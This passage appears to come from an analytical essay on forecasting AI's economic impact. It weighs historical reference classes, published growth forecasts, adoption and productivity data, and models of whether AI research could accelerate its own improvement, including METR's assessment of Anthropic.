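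The median is less sensitive to extreme values, but a small change in the weights can still move it a lot. It would remain 1.28 even if the fastest class implied a millionfold increase. If the weight on the slowest class fell from 51% to 49%, however, the median would jump to 2.59.

A delay before growth speeds up changes this forecast even more than the weights on the classes do. Suppose growth reaches the fastest class's rate, but only after five years at 2.5% a year. Output then rises 36-fold instead of 1,024-fold, and the mean for all three classes drops from 104 to about 5. Hanson's growth modes and human evolution suggest the sharpest breaks, but neither gives a reliable date.

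It also makes a difference what one averages. The same three forecasts, with the original weights, can give four different "average" growth rates:

| Quantity averaged | Steady growth with the same average |
|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3.7% a year |
| Number of doublings in ten years | 12% a year |
| Yearly growth rate | 14.5% a year |
| Output after ten years | 59% a year |

None of these averages suits every purpose. If each doubling of income does people about the same amount of good, the second row is a sensible summary of how much better off they can expect to be. A finance ministry planning next year's budget has little use for any of them, since it needs to know the most likely outcome and how bad the alternatives could be. A forecaster who reports an average should at least include the separate forecasts and their weights, because the average is an outcome that none of the classes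 predicts.

### What published forecasts rest on

The best-known low forecast, from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), does not directly use a historical class. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's work that firms could profitably give to AI within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on that work, about 14%. This gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The method treats AI much like the light bulb, as a technology that saves money on existing tasks and stops adding to growth once everyone has adopted it.

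*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the headline figure leaves out new tasks, although Acemoglu grants that these could be worth more than the savings on old ones. The estimate is also out of date. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the low forecasts consider only the abilities of models such as GPT-4. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the length of software and research tasks AI can complete with about a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower pace, that is roughly a twentyfold increase in two and a half years.

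In a 2024 response to Acemoglu, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated how much AI would add to annual productivity growth in two ways. Extrapolating from the spread of electricity in Europe and of digital technology in the United States, they got 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. Using Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence on each input, the result was 0.07 to 1.24 points, with a median of about 0.7. Working from the details of AI therefore gave a wider range than choosing between the two past technologies.

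The standard high forecast came from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked whether world output might grow by 30% a year at some point this century, and concluded that neither economic theory nor long-run history gave good reason to dismiss the idea. He drew on the long acceleration in growth since the start of farming, which could resume if AI restored the link between output and ideas. This comparison doesn't require AI to resemble earlier technologies, such as the plough or the steam engine, in any other way.

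Economists and AI researchers still disagree by about this much. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to what each side thinks AI will be able to do. Most AI researchers who publish high forecasts expect systems that match people at almost any intellectual task, while most economists do not model such systems. One of the five futures that O'Neill and colleagues chart is human extinction, which cannot usefully be averaged with the others.

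*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, covers the whole range in one framework. It models the American economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI.

| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI | Earlier forecasts of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher | Acemoglu, OECD |
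| Substantial change | 8.3% higher | Aghion and Bunel, and banks and consultancies in 2023 |
| Extreme change | 32% higher, with growth reaching 15% a year | Davidson's later work, the "AI 2027" scenario |

Korinek and colleagues' extreme case has much faster growth in 2030 than Jones and Tonetti's computer case, although Jones worked on both papers. Jones and Tonetti infer the speed of automation from the past, whereas Korinek and colleagues assume it. In their extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. No earlier technology has taken over work nearly that fast, so a forecaster who insists on a precedent would have to rule the scenario out. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, and they leave out robots and some of the ways AI could speed up research. Tadepalli finds that AI research becomes self-sustaining in 49% of simulations.

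Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time or money it would save, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs, but did not ask for a growth forecast. With the median answers as inputs, output in the model is about 8% higher by 2030, close to the scenario of substantial change. Respondents may never have thought about electricity or the Industrial Revolution, but part of the forecast still depends on how economists read the past, because the model assumes that tasks are weak links, with an elasticity of 0.5.

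## What adoption, productivity and income shares can show

There are now about four years of data on AI in the economy since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Surveys track how many people use AI, and national accounts record what companies spend on it and total output. So far these data have helped little in choosing between past cases, because most of the figures are about what one would expect at this stage whether AI is a technology like electricity or the start of a new growth mode.

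### Evidence that separates two classes

An observation helps a forecaster choose between two reference classes only if it is more likely under one than under the other. How much it helps depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (probability under one class / probability under the other)

Suppose a forecaster assigns an 80% probability to AI being like electricity and 20% to AI starting a new growth mode, which is odds of 4 to 1. A few years after AI's launch, productivity growth has not changed. If AI is like electricity, unchanged growth this early is almost certain, say 95%. If AI will start a new growth mode, unchanged growth is still likely, say 70%, because a new mode begins as a small part of the economy. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.7, or about 1.36, so the odds rise to 5.4 to 1 and the probability that AI is like electricity rises to only about 84%.

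Now suppose AI takes over most of the work of a large occupation within a year, and the forecaster thinks this is five times as likely under a change of growth mode as under the electricity case. The odds in favor of electricity fall to about 1.1 to 1, and its probability drops to 52%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one surprising event can outweigh years of unsurprising ones.

A forecaster can easily give too much weight to repeated reports of flat productivity. Firms that have not reorganised by spring probably won't have done so by summer, so after the first quarterly report of flat productivity, the next four are likely under either reference class and add little evidence. Treating all five as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, would wrongly raise the probability of the electricity class to 95%.

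The probabilities also depend on how one expects a change of growth mode to unfold. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth right up to a sudden break. On that view, flat productivity before the break is as likely as it is if AI follows the pattern of electricity, so productivity figures could not distinguish the two cases in advance.

### Tests of an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for whether growth is approaching a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI make it accelerate sharply (*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, 2015; published in a journal in 2021). He thinks the answer depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs. Suppose the price of computing halves. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, firms' spending on computing doubles relative to their other spending. Computing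 then becomes a larger part of the economy, and its fast improvement matters more and more. If the elasticity is 0.5, relative spending falls by about 30% and computing matters less.

Nordhaus looked for six signs:

- capital replacing labour easily
- faster productivity growth
- a rising share of income for the owners of capital
- more capital per unit of output
- a rising share for information capital, such as computers and software
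- more productivity growth that standard accounts miss

He concluded that the singularity was not near.

In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues revisit these tests with a monthly Transformation Tracker. They keep the tests on productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. They leave out the ease of replacing labour and the growth missing from the accounts, because timely figures are hard to get. They also leave out capital per unit of output, because it could move either way. It would rise if many data centres were built before they automated much, but fall if machines did most of the work, because each unit of capital would then produce more.

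They also include output growth, interest rates, energy use and other measures of capital, for twelve indicators in all. They simulate how each indicator might have varied since 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated values counts as strong evidence of a transformation, one between the 80th and the 95th as mild evidence, and one in the lowest fifth as evidence against a transformation. The table compares their grades for 1 July 2026 with what one would expect if AI resembled electricity.

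| Indicator | If growth is about to explode | If AI is like electricity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Far above its old range | Near its old range | Neutral |
| Labour productivity and total factor productivity | Growth keeps rising | Little change for years, then perhaps a surge | Both neutral |
| Real interest rate | Much higher | Little change | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Heads towards 100% | Roughly stable | Strong |
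| Capital's share along the supply chain (two measures) | Heads towards 100% | Roughly stable | Both neutral |
| Information equipment, software and research as parts of the capital stock (three measures) | Keep rising | Rise for a while | Two mild, one strong |
| Energy consumption and electricity generation | Much faster growth | Somewhat faster growth | One neutral, one mild |

If all twelve indicators had only varied around their 2010 levels, two or three would probably have earned a mild or strong grade by chance. Six earned one, but the lab still sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Both strong grades went to series that have been rising for a long time. Because the lab compares each reading with its 2010 level, a long-running trend can earn a strong grade just by continuing, even if AI has no effect on it. The grades measure only how unusual a reading would be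 if nothing had changed, so a forecaster would still need to estimate how likely the same reading would be if a transformation had begun.

A real shift in income shares might not raise growth much at first either. In the simple model that treats human labour as the fixed input, if productivity grows by 1% a year and wages fall from 67% to 60% of income, growth rises only from 1.5% to 1.7%. Growth rises sharply only when wages become a small part of income.

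The supply-chain measures are more informative about that possibility. Suppose a server sells for $100. Its maker pays $30 in wages, $40 to the owners of capital and $30 for parts, and the parts makers split their revenue equally between workers and owners. Capital receives $55 in total. If that figure reached $100, machines could produce more machines without any paid human work. In electronics manufacturing, capital's share measured this way is flat or falling slightly. This measure covers the whole industry rather than AI services in particular, but it gives no sign that people are becoming less necessary for making the hardware.

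Interest rates might give earlier warning, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. In one standard version, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth in consumption they expect. With impatience of 1%, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Actual real rates are high by recent standards but far below 11%.

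Interest rates can also rise for other reasons. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that most people attribute the rise mainly to spending on AI, but that another explanation is that investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. Neither explanation depends on anyone expecting explosive growth.

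### Productivity and time saved

US businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the bureau's March estimate of average growth in the current business cycle, 2.2% a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Growth was faster in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But productivity had grown at a 5.2% rate in the third quarter of 2025, and then rose only 2.1% over the following year.

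The history of electricity would lead us to expect steady growth of about 2% at this stage, particularly if firms are in the dip of a J-curve. AI may still have contributed to that growth. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) points out that the recent trend already includes the contribution of earlier digital technology, including older kinds of machine learning. If that contribution is fading, generative AI has to replace it just to keep productivity growing at the usual rate.

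Surveys of workers give a more direct estimate of AI's contribution. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports how many extra hours people say they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The time saved rose from 1.4% of all working hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, or by about half a percentage point a year. If workers spent all the saved time on equally productive work, AI would account for about a quarter of current productivity growth. Half a point a year is well above Acemoglu's forecast of less than 0.1 points and somewhat below the 0.8 to 1.3 points that Aghion and Bunel got by extrapolating from electricity and digital technology.

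The estimate could be too high or too low. Workers may overstate the time they save or spend it on longer breaks. But the survey misses work that a firm has handed to AI entirely, because no worker is left to report the time saved.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports from the same survey that 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing the 2.2% by that share suggests that users save about 5.5% of their hours. If everyone else started using AI and saved as much, the total would also reach about 5.5%, and the gain would then stop, as it did with the light bulb. For AI to raise growth for longer, it has to save each user more time or take over some work entirely.

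### How widely people use AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI differ widely. Baily and colleagues compare a Census Bureau survey, in which about 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026, with a McKinsey survey that put the figure at 88% in November 2025. The Census Bureau samples 200,000 firms, few of them large. McKinsey surveys whoever is willing to answer, and many of its respondents work for big corporations. Both surveys can be accurate if large firms use AI far more than small ones.

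By late 2026, 25.0% of workplaces used AI, according to Census Bureau data reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That was 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms used AI, but growth in use had slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. These figures are not comparable with those from before November 2025, when the bureau broadened its question to cover AI use in any business function.

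More US employees are using AI at work, and they are using it more often. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in August 2025, 45% used it at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. A year later, Gallup put these figures at 53% and 16%. The share using it daily therefore grew by more than half, while the share using it at all grew by less than a fifth.

Counting users can make AI seem further along than electricity was at a similar stage. The figures for electrification measure how much of the work motors did. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899 and 25% ten years later. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it, which was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog. On this rough comparison, AI has taken less than four years to get about as far as electric motors had by 1900,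 almost two decades after the first power stations. That is a good reason to expect a shorter delay. But people also adopted the internet quickly, and growth didn't change much, so the speed of adoption is weak evidence for a new growth mode. If AI use had stalled, a forecaster would have had to consider the class of technologies that disappointed almost everyone.

### Whether AI passes the tests for a lasting effect

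Besides adoption, Baily and colleagues check generative AI against the other criteria for a general-purpose technology. They give many examples of the further inventions such a technology should produce. ChatGPT let people talk to a model they could previously reach only through a program or a specialised website. Coding assistants that used to suggest single lines now edit and test whole files. Other software connects models to robots, so that a robot can map a room and track its position.

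One way to judge whether the technology keeps improving is to look for better performance at the same cost, because a model that is twice as good and twice as expensive does not raise productivity. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months until 2024. A graphics chip that cost $349 in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, while one that cost $299 in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion, or nearly sixty times as much computing per dollar.

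The boom has since interrupted part of this progress. Baker notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades. A shortage can temporarily raise prices even as chips improve, but firms that pay more for the same computing get less out of each new design.

Baily and colleagues find less evidence that generative AI is an invention in the method of invention. Their examples of how it can help research, such as filling gaps in telescope images and simulating drug trials, are plausible, but their measures of how much it has helped so far are more doubtful. Patents related to AI rose by about half, but they had reached that level by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI close to words such as "research" when talking to investors, and scientists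 and programmers use Anthropic's Claude heavily relative to their numbers. These measures show interest and use, but they don't show that researchers are discovering more.

They call the evidence "suggestive" in their abstract, but in their conclusion they find strong evidence that generative AI has the *potential* to be both kinds of technology. The more cautious wording seems right, since they also doubt whether many firms will reorganise and whether models can discover the laws behind what they observe. The proofs of 2026 make the last doubt less serious, at least in mathematics. Even if generative AI clearly met the criteria, that would mainly rule out the light bulb as a comparison. Electricity and printing were also general-purpose technologies, so these criteria barely help distinguish gradual change from a new growth mode.

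### Work that AI can do alone

The choice between those two depends more on whether AI can replace workers. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests this directly. They give AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and count how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

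These scores could affect the economy quite suddenly, because somebody has to check the AI's work. Suppose the AI costs almost nothing, checking a project costs a fifth as much as doing it, and a person redoes every project that fails.

| Projects done well enough | Cost of checking | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | −17.5% |
| 21% | 20% | 1% |
| 41.3% | 20% | 21.3% |

A client would have lost money by using the best agent of 2025, would roughly break even with an agent that scored 21%, and would save a fifth of the cost with the best agent of late 2026. Measured productivity could therefore stay flat through most of the improvement and then change within a year or two. Clients would also need to trust the new system enough to try it. The projects are ones a freelancer can finish at a computer from a written brief, which excludes most physical work and many jobs that depend on knowing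 the customer.

Employers have so far replaced few people with AI. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include jobs that firms never advertised, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. Over a year, that is fewer than one American job in a thousand. The monthly layoff counts are erratic. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, and a company that is short of money may prefer to blame AI.

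How much the Remote Labor Index should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster thinks limits AI's effects. Forecasters who compared AI with semiconductors because computers could do only a narrow set of tasks should be surprised by a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, and might reasonably consider it five times more likely under a change of growth mode. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to get far ahead of its use, so the same rise is almost no evidence for forecasters who share their view. Those forecasters should change their forecasts more if clients started giving AI most of this work.

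### Why data centres are weak evidence

Companies' heavy spending on AI raises measured output before AI has made anyone more productive. Lichtenberg cites Goldman's estimate that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of total output. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

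National accounts count a new data centre as output, just as they count a new hotel, whether or not anyone uses it. They also subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on servers, including $70 million on foreign chips, investment rises by $100 million but domestic output rises by only $30 million. An increase in investment equal to 2.1% of output over four years would add about half a percentage point a year to growth if American firms made everything, and considerably less after subtracting imported chips. Some data centre construction also displaces other work. Rainey reports that housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate as data centres displaced homebuilding, and Baker describes businesses that cannot find construction workers.

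Spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies built as many data centres next year as this year, the construction would add nothing to next year's growth rate, although whatever people produced with the finished centres could. The extra construction jobs, which Goldman puts at 319,000 since 2022, also end when the buildings are complete.

A forecaster would expect heavy investment if AI were about to start a new growth mode, but also if it were a technology like electricity, which required building power stations, or if investors were mistaken. Baily and colleagues note that past investment booms of this kind did substantial damage when the forecasts behind them proved wrong. The boom is good evidence that investors expect large profits. But investors have the same few past cases to learn from as everyone else, and AI could earn them large profits without changing the economy's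 growth rate.

### Figures that arrive too late

Early estimates of total output are often wrong by more than the effect a forecaster is looking for. On 29 October 2026 the Commerce Department estimated that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. Four weeks later it raised the estimate to 4.3%, partly because businesses had invested more in AI and software (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Productivity figures can change more than a year later. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figures for 2024 and 2025 because people had worked fewer hours than it had estimated.

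Even perfect figures would take time to separate two similar forecasts, because productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If this variation follows a bell curve and each year is independent of the last, the time a forecaster typically needs before the evidence favours the correct class by five to one is

years needed ≈ 3.2 × (usual yearly variation / gap between the two forecasts)²

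Suppose growth usually varies by one percentage point. If two reference classes imply growth of 2% and 2.5% a year, a forecaster needs about thirteen years of data to tell them apart. If they imply 2% and 4%, one year is usually enough. Productivity data can therefore identify a new growth mode quite quickly once it is well under way, but they are nearly useless for spotting one early.

Waiting for growth figures to show an acceleration may leave little time to act. Suppose annual growth doubles each year, from 2.5% to 5%, 10%, 20% and then 40%. The 5% year could pass for an ordinary boom, so the 10% year would be the first clear sign. Statisticians would publish its full figures early in the next year, when growth was already on its way to 20%. Growth would then pass the threshold for explosive growth within about twelve months. A government that needed two years to replace taxes on wages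 would have had to start when the latest annual figure was still 5% to finish by then.

Waiting for clear figures makes more sense for decisions that people can make quickly or reverse easily. For slower decisions, people need signs that appear before national output changes. AI companies' laboratories are an obvious place to look, because AI could speed up research there long before it changed how most firms work.

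## Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

Electric motors drove the machines that made more electric motors, but people had to think of every improvement in the design. An AI system that can do research could help design a successor that is better at designing the next one. Most forecasts of explosive growth depend on a loop like this. Roodman's curve rises without limit because extra output funds extra ideas, and Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump because an AI could work on its own design. Hanson doesn't say what causes his growth modes, but self-improving AI is an obvious candidate for the cause of the next one. If forecasters found a strong loop of this kind inside AI companies, they would have good reason to doubt the comparison with electricity, even if productivity were still growing at 2% a year.

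### When the loop accelerates

AI already helps with AI research, so some kind of loop exists. For progress to keep accelerating, the help has to grow faster than the research gets harder. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it does on a given chip, and let R be research effort. Economists usually assume that

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find, as happened with computer chips.

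Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A and

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes twelve months.

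| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 times as long | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.07 times as long | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8, 15.8 |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. The last row has the same β, but the AI researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that progress slows down.

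Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, so the formula must stop working at some point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this point depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop. In the first row, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days and the twentieth about 12 hours. If each doubling needed a new three-month training run, the acceleration would end with the fifth doubling. Software would then keep doubling every three months, which is a 16-fold improvement each year.

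As Ord shows, a fixed generation time rules out infinite progress by a definite date, however large each improvement is, but growth could still keep accelerating. For example, if a new system arrived every six months and was first 2, then 4, then 8 times as good as its predecessor, growth would speed up forever without reaching infinity. Ord also notes that a model of efficiency gives only a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper to run.

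### Estimates of the returns

Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, so acceleration requires returns above 1. Chips, with returns of about 5, would have met this condition easily. For AI, a forecaster can estimate returns by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at tasks it can already do, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. These rates give returns of 1.07.

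Tadepalli also lists estimates from other kinds of software. The table converts four of these figures into growth paths, assuming that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Returns | Length of each doubling | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 15% longer than the last | No limit |
| AI at tasks it can already do | 1.07 | 4% shorter | 23 years |
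| Image recognition | 1.2 | 11% shorter | 9 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 28% shorter | 3.6 years |

Passing the threshold is therefore not enough to cause a sudden explosion. With returns of 1.07, the fifth doubling still takes ten months, and a company might not notice the acceleration among the other causes of good and bad years.

The estimates are also very uncertain. Tadepalli's 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, mostly because nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving. Epoch AI says in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls several-fold every year, and possibly tenfold or more. A tenfold fall would put the returns at about 2.7. AI progress never explodes in the fifth of Tadepalli's simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it explodes in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns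 that the overall 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects only the spread of published estimates.

Past returns may also overstate the returns to expect when AI companies cannot add chips quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains its 2026 model with three times the computing power it used in 2025. The old methods would have needed ten times the 2025 computing power to do as well, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient.

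That correction lowers the estimated returns by about a quarter. Davidson considers this a small effect, but it would reduce the estimate of 1.07 to 0.81, which is below the threshold. The full correction may not apply, because Tadepalli relies mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them. Davidson asks AI companies to publish efficiency gains measured at a fixed scale, which would help settle the matter.

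Software progress may also depend on data that AI researchers cannot easily produce. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it only 3.7-fold. AI can filter text and write more of it, but if much of the gain from data came from collecting human writing that earlier models had not used, that gain will be hard to repeat.

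More AI researchers are also of limited use if they all lack the same skill. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The simple formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would be worth more than Radford, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition: AI must take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough.

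To estimate this, Tadepalli uses the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If longer tasks are harder, each doubling of that length removes about 60% of the work that only people can do. On these figures, AI has returns of 3.45 and easily meets the second condition. But assuming that longer tasks are harder may overstate AI's abilities, because deciding which experiment to run can take a person only a few minutes and still require years of experience.

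### Diminishing returns and scarce experiments

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) makes the most thorough case for doubting that AI would keep speeding up its own improvement for long. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The paper compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and even a better angler has fewer left to catch. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Even a slow decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement, so Thorstad thinks people who defend the claim need much stronger evidence than they have offered.

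Thorstad is right that AI researchers would face harder problems over time, but this alone does not stop the acceleration. Moore's law is one of Thorstad's main examples, but the returns to chip research were so high that, if the chips had been doing the research, the extra researchers gained from better chips would have far outweighed the extra difficulty. Drugs may be a better example for Thorstad, because a new drug does not make the next one easier to discover.

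The argument is stronger as a warning about how long high returns can last. Estimates of β come from a limited stretch of progress, and a loop that made AI a thousand times as efficient would go far beyond it. If β were 0.5 for the first five doublings and 1.5 after that, software would improve 32-fold at an accelerating pace, and then progress would slow. That would still be a large change, though much smaller than the one Thorstad argues against.

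Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a program can speed up nine-tenths of its work without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole program runs at most ten times as fast. The same limit applies to research if its tasks cannot replace each other at all. If they can to some extent, and people move to the tasks that AI cannot do, the limit is

greatest possible speed-up = (1 / share left to people)^(1 / (1 − elasticity))

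If a tenth of the tasks are left to people, research could go up to 10 times as fast with an elasticity of 0, about 27 times with 0.3, and about 370 times with the 0.61 that Tadepalli uses. People who agree about what AI can do may therefore expect very different speedups.

Experiments are the most obvious bottleneck, because they need chips. A thousand AI researchers sharing the chips that a hundred used before will spend much of their time waiting. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of thinking multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments. With the number of chips fixed, doubling the thinking raises research effort by only 41%. The condition for acceleration becomes λ / 2 > β, so returns must exceed 2 instead of 1. None of the estimates in the last table reaches 2, although the one for language models comes close.

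Better software may also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would bring the threshold back towards 1. This helps less with the methods Davidson describes, because a company has to run large experiments to discover that they help. According to Tadepalli, whose own model leaves experiments out, estimates of how easily thinking can replace experiments range from not at all to very easily.

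### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how these forces balanced out. Then METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

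Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The removed parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not see the confidential version.) Progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which AI researchers do not speed up. If those normally provide half of all progress, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If thinking and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace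 of software progress takes nine times as much thinking. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times. The remaining ideas are also harder after months of faster progress, so the figure today may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about 12 times. Agreement between such estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed that it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the trial is evidence about the reliability of self-reports, not about how much current tools help.

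AI may not be the main cause of the faster pace either. In a late 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may have gained later from the same kind of training that had sped up OpenAI. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's pace did not roughly double until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with the change at OpenAI, because the assistants were not yet good enough.

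Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to the first half of this explanation. Three of its four measures of AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth showed no acceleration, but it tests models with no outside tools and only five attempts at each task, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

A new training method should raise the pace once, while a strong feedback loop should keep raising it. But Cotra points out that if ideas are getting harder to find, even a steady doubled pace would need growing help from AI. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump, but that this is harder to believe once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's view that AI is responsible for most of the present acceleration deserves some weight because its staff saw the missing evidence, though one company's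 record over one year is limited evidence.

### The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show a sharper change. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast, at a rate of about 0.156 a year. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%.

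The ratio is so large partly because earlier progress was so slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mainly through later stages of training. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

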